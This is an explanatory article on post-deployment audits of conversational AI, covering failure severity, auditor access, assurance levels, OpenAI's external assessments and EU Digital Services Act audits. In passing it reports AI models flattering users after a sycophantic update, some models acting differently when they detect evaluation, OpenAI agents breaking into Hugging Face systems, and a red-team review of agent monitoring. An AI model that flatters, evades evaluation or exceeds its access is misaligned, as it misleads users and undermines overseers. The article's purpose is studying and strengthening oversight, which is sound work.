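# Auditing deployed conversational AI: how logs, metrics and reports separate critical from non-critical failures

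## What an audit after deployment examines

A conversational AI system answers people in ordinary language, by text or voice. It is usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a reply piece by piece. Insurers, banks, shops and public offices run such systems as chat assistants, and the company that runs one is its provider. An audit is a documented examination of the system against stated criteria, and the auditor is responsible for its conclusions. After deployment, when the public is using the system, the auditor can use real conversations and complaints about them to try to establish what goes wrong, how badly and how often.

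A hypothetical insurer's chat assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, where a conversation is one session between a user and the system. In 100 of them, or one in 10,000, the assistant makes a critical failure, which is a failure so severe that a single case calls for action under a rule set in advance. The auditor does not know this number. In one of these 100 conversations, a customer writes that he has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether his policy covers a visit to the emergency department. The assistant tells him to wait for a decision on his claim. In another conversation, which is harmless, a customer asks five questions and the assistant opens every reply with the same welcome.

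Both conversations are failures, meaning that the system does something it should not do or omits something it should do. They differ in severity, which is how bad the consequences of a failure are or could be, regardless of how often it happens. The failure in the chest pain conversation is just as severe if the man ignores the advice and calls an ambulance, because following it could have harmed him. The repeated greeting is a non-critical failure, which matters because of how often it happens, and the insurer can handle it in routine improvement. Many cases fall between these two, and auditors use graded scales to place them.

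### The parts of the system

The customer sees one chat window, but the system behind it has several parts. The model writes the replies, guided by instructions (the "system prompt") that the provider places before every conversation. A search function retrieves documents, such as the policy terms, and adds them to the model's input. Tools let the model use other software, for instance to look up the status of a claim. Safety filters check messages and replies for dangerous content. The interface displays the result, and a handover function passes difficult cases to the insurer's staff.

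The chest-pain failure could start at any of these links. The model may misread the message. The instructions may require the model to answer every question about cover with the claims procedure. The search may return the page on claims but miss the page on emergencies. The claims tool may return "decision pending", which the model then turns into advice. A filter that looks for words about suicide may miss "tight chest". The interface may cut off a long reply before the line about calling an ambulance. Or the assistant may respond correctly but hand the customer over to a queue that nobody staffs at night.

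Real systems have failed at several of these points. On April 16, 2026, the AI company Anthropic added two sentences to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming assistant, to cap the length of replies. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the sentences on April 20, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Failures can also come from the machines that run a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that at first sent 0.8% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers. After a routine change in how the company spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

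*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal assistant that Wu designed and ran. A logging bug put an error page into the stored text that the model worked from. The model turned the error messages into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent this to its user as a routine digest without setting off any alarm. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible", meaning that an internal error produces false text that is fluent and fits the context. In the same system, a messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters, so the reader saw something different from what the assistant had sent.

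An auditor who reads only the reply will often blame the wrong part of the system. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts fifteen kinds of failure into three groups (reasoning, input and context, system and operation) and describes how engineers misattribute them. For example, engineers mistake an unstable tool for bad logic in the model, or two conflicting instructions for an unreliable model. The warning about diagnosis is sound, but Vinay goes too far in concluding that all of these are failures of the system and none of the model. By Vinay's own account, failures in the reasoning group arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct.

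*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) adds the question of who is responsible. It covers systems in which a language model plans steps and calls tools, and it records responsibility alongside the type of failure, the stage of the work and the capability involved. It draws on 397 failure records from the literature and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. Programmers' bug discussions are a good source for kinds of failure but a poor guide to how often an insurer's customer would meet one.

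In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole from a part, such as one component tested in isolation. They want auditors of the companies that develop the most capable models to examine the whole organisation. An insurer that buys its model from such a company can make the same error on a smaller scale. An auditor can learn very little about the insurer's search function, filters or night queue from the developer's good test results.

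### Why tests before release fall short

Providers commonly test a system before releasing it to the public. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call such tests valuable but inherently limited. Testers mostly work in controlled settings. A model can also answer the same message differently a second time, so one good answer in a test does not guarantee another. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

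An audit also examines how people use the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, less often than a control group who used their own methods, mostly web search or existing knowledge. The transcripts explain part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Tests with exam questions or with patients simulated by another language model did not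 predict these results.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages do not carry over to the insurer's assistant. The mechanism probably does, since customers may describe their symptoms less completely than testers. Where a tester writes "I have chest pain radiating into my left arm", a customer may write "do you cover A&E, feeling a bit tight" and mention the arm four messages later, if at all.

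The conditions a system runs in also change. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point to shifts in the data a system receives, users who adapt their behaviour to its answers, and unplanned uses. If the insurer changes its emergency cover in October, a test from September covers the old terms. Sometimes the test conditions were wrong from the start. In Wu's system, one component looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it in a fourth. The component ran in a reduced mode for five days without anyone noticing. The tests all passed because the developers had laid out the test files according to the same mistaken assumption.

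Updates are the third source of trouble, and the evidence for this is plentiful. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of the model behind ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and fed their anger. The company's standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the test and trial results were good. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, within days of the release, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts.

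One of the faults in Claude Code was harder to detect. To save money, Anthropic changed the software to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests, and use by the company's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle that long, which few testers think to create. User complaints led the company to the cause.

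### Evidence from a system in use

After release, an auditor has three kinds of evidence. A log is the stored record of a conversation and of what the system did during it, including the documents it retrieved and the tools it called if the provider keeps them. A metric is a number computed from many logs, such as an error rate or the share of conversations that the assistant hands to a person. A report is an account of a failure sent in by someone such as a user, employee or researcher. The man with chest pain leaves a log in any case. His conversation may well appear as a success in a metric that counts conversations closed without staff, and there is a report only if he or someone close to him writes one.

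Monitoring is the ongoing measurement of a system in use, usually by the company that runs it. In the NIST publication, Rao and colleagues identified six categories of monitoring from three workshops held with practitioners in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The examples in the table apply these categories to the insurer's assistant.

| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | After a change of policy terms, the assistant quotes the old excess |
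| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | The claims tool times out on Monday mornings, and the assistant answers without it |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Customers believe they are chatting with a member of staff |
| Security | Does the system withstand attacks and misuse? | A stranger talks the assistant into revealing another person's claim |
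| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Replies about refusals leave out a notice that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Customers who write poor English abandon valid claims more often than others |

The six categories sort what a provider can measure but do not rank it by severity, so a trivial failure and a fatal one can fall in the same category. The advice to the man with chest pain belongs under functionality, though it could reasonably go under human factors and compliance too. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. None of the six is mainly about harm to an individual customer. Vadlamani and colleagues, who turn the six into audit targets, widen the security category to "safety and security", which narrows this gap a little.

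The NIST publication leaves open how monitoring relates to auditing. One workshop participant asked what the difference was, and the publication's final list of unsettled questions includes this one. Vadlamani and colleagues nearly merge the two, proposing that an audit continuously estimate the risk that a system breaks a stated constraint. There is good reason to want this, since these systems change so fast. But an auditor has to judge against criteria whether the system is acceptable and sign that judgment, whereas monitoring can run for years without anyone having to make one. The auditor may use the provider's monitoring as evidence.

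That evidence needs checking, because automatic checks mostly find problems someone has already anticipated. Wu had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on the assistant, but documented 22 failures in eight weeks that raised no usable alarm. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. In a review of 15 of the incidents, Wu found that the 827 checks had prevented none in advance, though their rate of blocking repeats was 87%. The study covers one system, examined by its owner, and Wu selected the failures because they raised no usable alarm, so the figures can't be generalized to chat assistants as a whole. They also exclude failures that no one has noticed yet.

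### The steps of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, sets out an order of work long established in other fields. Auditors define the criteria, obtain access, collect and verify information, reach findings and conclusions, and write the final report. The standard has a single step for findings, but an audit of a chat assistant needs one for the severity of failures and another for their frequency, because the two call for different methods.

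1. Fix the criteria. Before anyone opens a log, the auditor writes down what counts as a failure and which failures count as critical. "Any reply that could delay emergency care" would be one such rule.
2. Obtain access. Depending on who the auditor is, this can mean anything from the public chat window to the insurer's internal records.
3. Collect evidence. The auditor gathers logs, metrics and reports and checks them against each other, for instance by looking for the stored conversation behind a complaint, or by asking whether the logs really cover all 1,000,000 conversations.
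4. Rate the failures. Reviewers read suspect conversations, usually with the help of software, and give each failure a severity.
5. Estimate the rates. Nobody can read a million conversations a month with care, so the auditor reasons from a part to the whole. A good estimate for the insurer would land near 100 critical failures and would come with a statement of how far off it might be.
6. Conclude. The auditor states which criteria the system met, over what period and with what confidence.

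An audit sets its criteria first because people can draw opposing conclusions from the same data. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, and found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, under which a given score meant the same for both groups. Both sides relied on the same underlying data, as Vadlamani and colleagues recount. Without criteria fixed beforehand, the insurer could likewise look at the chest-pain conversation and argue that the assistant had correctly answered a question about cover.

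Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or users' behaviour changes. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as expired when those conditions no longer apply. For the insurer, a clean result from June would cover the model, instructions and documents in use that month, and a new model in July would be enough to justify another audit.

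## Who audits and what they may see

An auditor's access to the chest-pain conversation depends largely on who the auditor is. Someone on the insurer's staff can look it up in the logs, but a university researcher can only try to provoke a similar conversation through the chat window.

Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish five kinds of auditor and assign each a typical level of access. The names of the levels come from software testing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) define them for AI models in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. With black-box access, the auditor can send messages and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training), the training data and the development documents.

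This scale describes an auditor's access to the model. An auditor could have the weights and still never see a customer's message, so an audit of real use needs a separate column for access to conversations.

| Auditor | Access to the system | Real conversations | Independence from the provider | Failures it is well placed to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | White-box | All that the provider stores | Low | Rare failures deep in the logs; faults in the search function or the tools |
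| Contracted third party | Grey-box | Those the contract opens | Partial, since the provider is usually the client | Failures that the internal team overlooked or rated too mildly |
| Regulator or government agency | Grey-box or white-box | Those that a law or an agreement opens | High | Breaches of legal duties; gaps between the provider's records and its public statements |
| Outside researcher or civil society group | Black-box | Usually none, only its own test conversations | High | Failures that a well-chosen question provokes, such as worse answers to poor English |
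| User | Black-box | Their own | High | Failures that nobody at the provider expected |

The first row suits an AI developer better than an insurer. The insurer rents its model, so its internal team probably cannot open the weights. The team can read every log, instruction and retrieved document, which is more useful for this audit because searching the million conversations for "chest pain" requires only the logs. Its weak point is judgment, because the managers who told the assistant to answer questions about cover with the claims procedure may also decide whether "wait for a decision" counts as a failure. Hurel and colleagues warn that pace and commercial pressure can give developers blind spots despite good intentions, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for bringing in outsiders.

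A researcher who can only question the assistant is likely to miss rare critical failures. Suppose she holds 1,000 test conversations that resemble those of ordinary customers. If one in 10,000 such conversations contains a critical failure, she has about a 90% chance of finding none. She can improve her odds by deliberately asking about emergencies, and might then find the chest-pain failure within an hour. That would prove the failure possible, but she would still know little about how often customers encounter it.

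Users see even less of the system, but they know things that no log contains, such as that the man did wait at home. Few of them work from stated criteria or are accountable for their conclusions, so they normally contribute a report for an auditor to follow up. Vadlamani and colleagues still count them as auditors, arguing that no single party sees all of a complex system and that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that controlled tests miss.

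Government bodies differ in their powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests OpenAI's products under a voluntary agreement. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user, helped CAISI's experts understand how the system was built, and they later tested the released version. Such testers still mostly study conversations they have created themselves, whereas a regulator with a statutory right of access can demand the logs of real conversations.

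A contracted third party's access is the least predictable because it depends on the contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When developers give more access, they usually negotiate each contract individually, and the public rarely learns the terms.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much an audit relies on the company's own claims. They designed the scale for developers of the most capable models, so it applies to the insurer only by analogy.

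An AAL-1 audit covers one system over a limited period. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about that system's properties. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level that current practice reaches. At the insurer, the auditor might get a test account, the system prompt and 5,000 logs exported by the insurer. Even if the export is a fair sample, it has only about a 39% chance of containing any critical failure. The auditor also could not tell whether the insurer had left out the night hours, by accident or on purpose.

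At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. The insurer's auditor could now draw the sample herself, compare the numbers of stored logs and sessions on the servers, and ask staff why nobody answers the night queue. She would have a good chance of noticing a missing batch of logs, but would probably miss a few that someone had carefully altered before she arrived.

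At the higher levels, auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. AAL-4 means continuous verification that can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. AAL-3 presumably leaves some room for deception, since Brundage and colleagues say only that AAL-4 excludes it. They consider neither level technically and organisationally feasible yet. One reason may be that, as in the insurer's case, the audited company runs the computers that write the logs, so an auditor can rule out forgery only with a record the company could not have changed. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for developers of advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

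Audits cost more at higher levels, and automation will remove only part of that cost. Two engagements at OpenAI in 2026 show roughly how much labour is involved, though nobody has assigned them a level. In the summer, two researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks there, or six person-weeks in total. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If they work full time, that is about 104 person-weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, labour would cost $60,000 for the first engagement and a little over $1 million for the second, excluding computing costs.

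Several contributors to the proposal work at organisations that perform such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the scale is useful to sceptics too, because an auditor who has to name a level has to disclose which of the company's statements she accepted unchecked.

Under the same proposal, how often each part of a system is audited depends on how fast it changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment at regular intervals is enough. A new release or a serious incident triggers a separate review. For parts that can change at any moment, such as the configuration, Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring.

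Once a year, the insurer might therefore have an auditor examine who is allowed to approve new instructions for the assistant. Between visits, a program could compare the live system prompt every hour with the version she examined. She would know from any difference which findings to suspend until someone has reviewed it.

### Inside the provider's building

Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research were placed at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, and their placement shows what an agreement on deep access has to settle. They studied the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, not customers' conversations. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), OpenAI gave them access to its internal codebase, the monitoring system's prompts and configuration details, and internal documentation. The two also interviewed about a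 dozen researchers and engineers.

OpenAI staff accompanied the METR and Redwood evaluators on site, and the evaluators used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They wrote a 61-page internal report for the company. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Both expect more transparency in future evaluations. They said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. An agreement that included a return visit would have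 let them check.

The redaction terms could have been different without revealing any secrets. Earlier in the year, METR assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The summer summary gives readers no such assurance.

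Confidentiality agreements can let a company do more than redact an auditor's report. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the published text. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. A legal team may have good reason to check for confidential details, but requiring approval from a communications team, which looks after the company's reputation, is much harder to reconcile with an independent audit.

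Auditors and companies also have to negotiate when findings can be published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. This is sensible for a security hole, because early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker for the insurer's emergency advice, because attackers gain nothing from knowing about that failure, while customers who learn of it can ignore the assistant and call an ambulance.

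A clean room, a stricter version of the provider-owned laptop, is a closed workspace where the auditor can read and analyse data but can take out only results that someone has checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, where only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The insurer could open its logs this way. The auditor would leave with counts, severity ratings and perhaps a few anonymised excerpts, but not the full conversations.

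In all these arrangements, the length of the stay limits what an auditor can read. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They were at first allowed two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. At two minutes per conversation and eight hours a day, the insurer's auditor could read 1,440 conversations in six days, or about 0.14% of a month's traffic.

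### Trade secrets, privacy and dependence on the client

AI companies worry that evaluators working on the inside could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypass of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after the work is over. For each they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls, such as access that expires and permission to see only what the task requires. The project, which Google supported, excludes models with niche applications, so it applies only partly to an insurer. Model theft is not a risk if the auditor never receives the weights, but at any company a forgotten password could realistically still open the log store a year later.

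Brundage and colleagues answer the secrecy objection by arguing that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. This is a strong reply, since an insurer that shows accountants its books can hardly call its chat instructions too secret for an auditor. But a company can also claim secrecy to keep embarrassing material out of an audit, and the contract has to address that.

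On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced assessment agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This protects readers against cuts to material that Apollo has seen, but helps less with material that OpenAI never hands over. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

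User privacy is a harder objection because the customers whose information is at stake have no part in the negotiations. The insurer can decide to show an auditor its system prompt, but the man who told its assistant about his chest pain never agreed that a stranger might read the conversation. The usual answer is to remove names and policy numbers and open only the sampled conversations to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. These measures protect customers but can remove evidence the auditor needs. If the insurer strips out all medical details, the chest-pain conversation looks like a routine exchange about the claims procedure, and the auditor will rate it harmless. Someone has to read the full text of at least the suspect conversations, and a clean room is probably the best place to do it.

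The third objection is that the auditor depends on the client. The insurer chooses the auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the result. That prevents direct payment for a favourable result, but it does not help much if the next contract depends on how the client felt about the last audit. An auditor who takes no fee is less dependent, but she still needs the company to grant her access again. Ownership can also raise doubts. The blogger thezvi cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

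Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties and to work on standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between an AI company and an audit firm. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Insurers could, for instance, pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each of them.

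A developer can influence even a well-paid and honest auditor by setting the scope of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results, which leaves the choice to the developer. Critics of OpenAI's November agreements focus on this control over scope. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessment team's members and chooses which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi points out that none of the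 four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Interview rules matter most for finding failures that no document records. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. At the insurer, a claims handler may know that the assistant tells people with emergencies to wait. Under such rules, she could tell the auditor only with her employer's knowledge, and she might well say nothing.

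OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right about the standards, and several of the terms are better than those of the summer pilot. For example, Transluce's six-week assessment may lead to a longer one with broader access in early 2027. But each of these improvements depends on OpenAI's consent, and a company with something to hide can refuse. Auditors would not need that consent if they had a legal right to the records.

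## Independent audits required by law

European Union law gives some auditors this right. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services such as social networks and search engines, requires the largest of them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly EU users, once the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated them. The insurer's assistant is much too small for this rule to apply, but its auditor could borrow most of the method because the Commission has written down the steps in detail.

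### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the DSA, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections, and users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists further duties, such as opening internal data to vetted researchers and publishing a repository of advertisements. The yearly audit covers all these duties and any codes of conduct that the company has signed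 under the DSA.

A legally required audit judges whether a company meets its legal duties, and conversations are only one kind of evidence for that. If ChatGPT told a man with chest pain to wait, the auditor would ask whether OpenAI had recognised bad medical advice as a risk to physical well-being, and whether its countermeasures were reasonable and effective. The rules do not require her to estimate how many users receive such advice each month.

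No audit of ChatGPT under the DSA has begun yet. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the first audited period to start four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation, and the auditor to complete the audit report within a year of that start. The Commission's announcement gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance but doesn't give the exact day of notification. If OpenAI was notified on August 31, the period starts on December 31, 2026, and the report is due at the end of 2027.

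Which conversations the audit will cover is unsettled. The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but it can also answer from what the model learned in training. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Tobias Mast's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (Leibniz-HBI, 2026) points out that on September 3 outsiders had only this brief statement to rely on, because the Commission had not published its decision.

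On a narrow reading, the audit covers only answers for which ChatGPT searches the web. OpenAI's wording is consistent with this reading. The company refers to "ChatGPT search" as the search service under the DSA, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. Such an audit would leave out much of ChatGPT's use in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put the number of search users there at 159.1 million, which they describe as only a fraction of all ChatGPT users in the EU.

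The main argument for a wider reading, in the same article, is that companies must assess risks from their service and its "related systems", which arguably include the chat function. The designation also does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, so a company can have one function in the strictest tier and another outside it. Mast adds the more basic difficulty that the DSA was made for services that pass on other people's content, whereas a chatbot also creates its own.

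The line would be hard to draw in practice. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so a user who asks about chest pain twice may get one answer with web sources and one without. Because the danger to the user is the same both times, the wider reading makes more sense for an audit of risks. Until the Commission or a court settles this, an auditor should state which reading they applied.

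### What the provider hands over

The provider selects the auditor after checking the auditor's independence, expertise and professional ethics. The two then sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit, the contact points for data requests, the timetable and a procedure for disputes. The auditor attaches this agreement to the audit report, so readers of the full report can see the terms.

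Before any audit procedure begins, the provider must give the auditor a description of its internal controls for each obligation, meaning the measures it uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance. It must also provide all present and past measurements, the benchmarks it uses to decide whether it complies, and its preliminary risk analysis if it has made one. Finally, it must explain who makes decisions, where it stores data and how its algorithms work together.

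For the insurer, this first delivery would include the system prompt's approval process, a map of the log store and all of the safety filter's monthly figures since launch. The auditor can use these figures to decide where to look first. For example, if the filter marked 400 conversations in May and 40 in June with no change in traffic, the auditor would start by investigating that drop.

After that, the auditor can request anything else she needs. Article 5 gives her access, without undue delay, to all data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and to computer systems, testing environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. The provider may not influence her choice of methods. These terms are much stronger than those of OpenAI's voluntary agreements. At the insurer, an auditor with these rights could demand the night-time logs, including their medical details, and interview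 the claims handler.

The word "necessary" weakens the auditor's right of access. If the provider and the auditor disagree about what the auditor needs, they first use the dispute procedure in a contract that the provider helped to write. What is necessary also depends on the obligation being audited. An auditor checking whether a company published its advertising repository on time has no claim to read conversations.

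### Criteria and materiality

Under the regulation, the auditor bases her criteria on the provider's benchmarks. This saves work, but it lets the provider influence the standard she applies. If the insurer's benchmark is the share of conversations closed without involving staff, the chest-pain failure counts in the insurer's favour.

The auditor also has to set a materiality threshold for each obligation, in words or in numbers. The provider's deviations, or errors in the information it supplied, cross this threshold if they would reasonably affect her conclusions, individually or added together, so the threshold is useful for separating critical from non-critical failures. At the insurer, a single reply that could delay emergency care might cross it. For repeated greetings, she might set the threshold at 5% of conversations, or 50,000 a month.

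The regulation sets no numerical threshold for critical failures, so the auditor has to use professional judgment, and a lenient threshold can decide the result. An auditor who tolerates up to 200 critical failures a month will find the insurer compliant even if she learns that there are exactly 100. She has to describe the threshold in the audit report, where readers can object to it.

### Three kinds of risk

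Every conclusion needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the European Commission defines as high but not absolute, without giving a percentage. To reach this level, the auditor first analyses how she might come to a wrong conclusion, and updates the analysis when new evidence warrants it.

Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service itself, its use and its context. It is higher for an assistant that answers questions about emergency cover than for one that gives opening hours. Control risk and detection risk concern misstatements, which are omissions or errors, deliberate or not, in what the provider tells or shows the auditor. Control risk is the risk that the provider's own controls fail to prevent a misstatement or to catch and correct it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters.

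Financial auditors often combine the three in a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

This formula, which the regulation does not prescribe, helps explain why weak controls mean more work for the auditor. Suppose the insurer falsely declares that no reply delays emergency care. The auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, and she accepts a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion. Detection risk may then be at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. If she finds that the safety filter never reacts to chest pain, she raises control risk to 100%, and the permitted detection risk falls to 10%.

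She can use these limits to work out how many conversations to read. For a 75% chance of seeing at least one of the month's 100 critical failures, she needs a random sample of about 14,000 conversations, and for a 90% chance she needs about 23,000. Both figures assume that she recognises the failure when she reads it. The result is less exact than it looks because the 50% and the 40% are her own guesses.

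Article 13 applies to the provider's assessment of systemic risks. The auditor examines how the provider identified the risks, how it considered their probability and severity, what sources it used and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor also checks whether the provider assessed new functions before release if they were likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) suggests that this duty may be especially significant for AI companies, whose models and features change quickly. If the DSA duties had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, an auditor could have asked whether the company should have treated its sycophantic update as likely to have a critical impact.

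### Tests and samples

The regulation separates tests, such as measurements and experiments, from "substantive analytical procedures", in which the auditor draws inferences from information. Sending the assistant 300 messages about chest pain is a test. Comparing the number of emergency questions in the logs with the number of handovers to staff is an analytical procedure.

The auditor must use both analytical procedures and tests on the provider's internal controls. To assess compliance itself, she must use analytical procedures, but she has to run tests only if she has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. If neither applies, she could approve the assistant's replies without testing any of them directly, though she would still have to test the controls meant to catch bad ones. Doubts can come from her own scepticism, outside indications such as official guidance, or events during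 the audit.

Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, addresses chat functions built on large language models. To examine whether a provider has reduced the risks of such a function, auditors should first assess the provider's controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. They should combine several methods, especially where the controls are weak, incomplete or inconclusive. The recital suggests analysing how the algorithms interact, examining logs and testing the system in a simulated environment. Recital 30 adds that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, and mentions adversarial tests on the live system as one option.

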